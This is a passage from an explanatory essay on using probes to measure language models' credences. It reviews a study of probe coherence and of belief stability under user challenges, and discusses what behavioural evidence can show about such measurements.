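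The study also tested whether the probabilities were coherent. It labelled "Given x, P" as neither true nor false when x was false, and otherwise gave it the same label as P. "Given x, P" can therefore be true only if P is true, so its probability of being true should not exceed that of P. This rule and three similar ones define coherence for each pair, and at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four exactly.

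Most violations were small. Dies and colleagues calculated the smallest root-mean-square change that would make each pair's nine probabilities coherent. The median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for definitions. This is only weak evidence that the models' own credences are nearly coherent, because they trained the probes on labels that followed these rules exactly. Accurate probes would therefore be nearly coherent whatever the models' credences were.

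To test behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities. The model first judged each statement true or false, then faced three challenges from a disagreeing user. The researchers measured how much the probability of its first answer changed after each challenge. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then 0.60, then 0.70, the average movement would be (0.10 + 0.25 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.15.

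Less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for definitions. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The consistent direction suggests a real relationship, but most individual results are too uncertain to establish it for a particular model and subject.

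Dies and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the probe to the labels does not show that its outputs equal the model's credences. The stability values also depended on the method used to estimate the conditional probabilities. A second method ranked beliefs similarly but put most stabilities close to 1.

### What behaviour can validate

Successful predictions are evidence that a probe measures something connected to the model's behaviour. The evidence is stronger if the task doesn't ask for the belief directly, as with the French translation, because a probe that only detected how the model answers true/false questions would be less likely to succeed there. It is also stronger if the probe predicts something that the model's own answers do not. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs on the probe's probability, not on the model's confidence in its first answer, so differences in that confidence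 may explain part of their result. Their main analysis also kept only pairs where the model's first answers agreed with the probe, so it provides little evidence about cases in which a model hides its belief.

Different credence scales can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a model's answers change less under challenge for statements that a probe scores at 0.9 than for those it scores at 0.7. Changing the scores to 0.8 and 0.6 would preserve that prediction. To choose between these scales, a researcher needs a theory that connects particular credences to particular actions, and the theory must include the model's preferences, as the umbrella example showed. Observing choices with many different stakes could narrow the range of possible scales, but only if the researcher knew how much value the model assigned to each outcome.

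Some beliefs would also affect more of a model's observable behaviour than others. A belief that Keynesian economics is broadly correct could affect its advice about a recession, its choice of sources and its forecasts of unemployment, while a belief that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even would affect almost nothing except its answer to that question.
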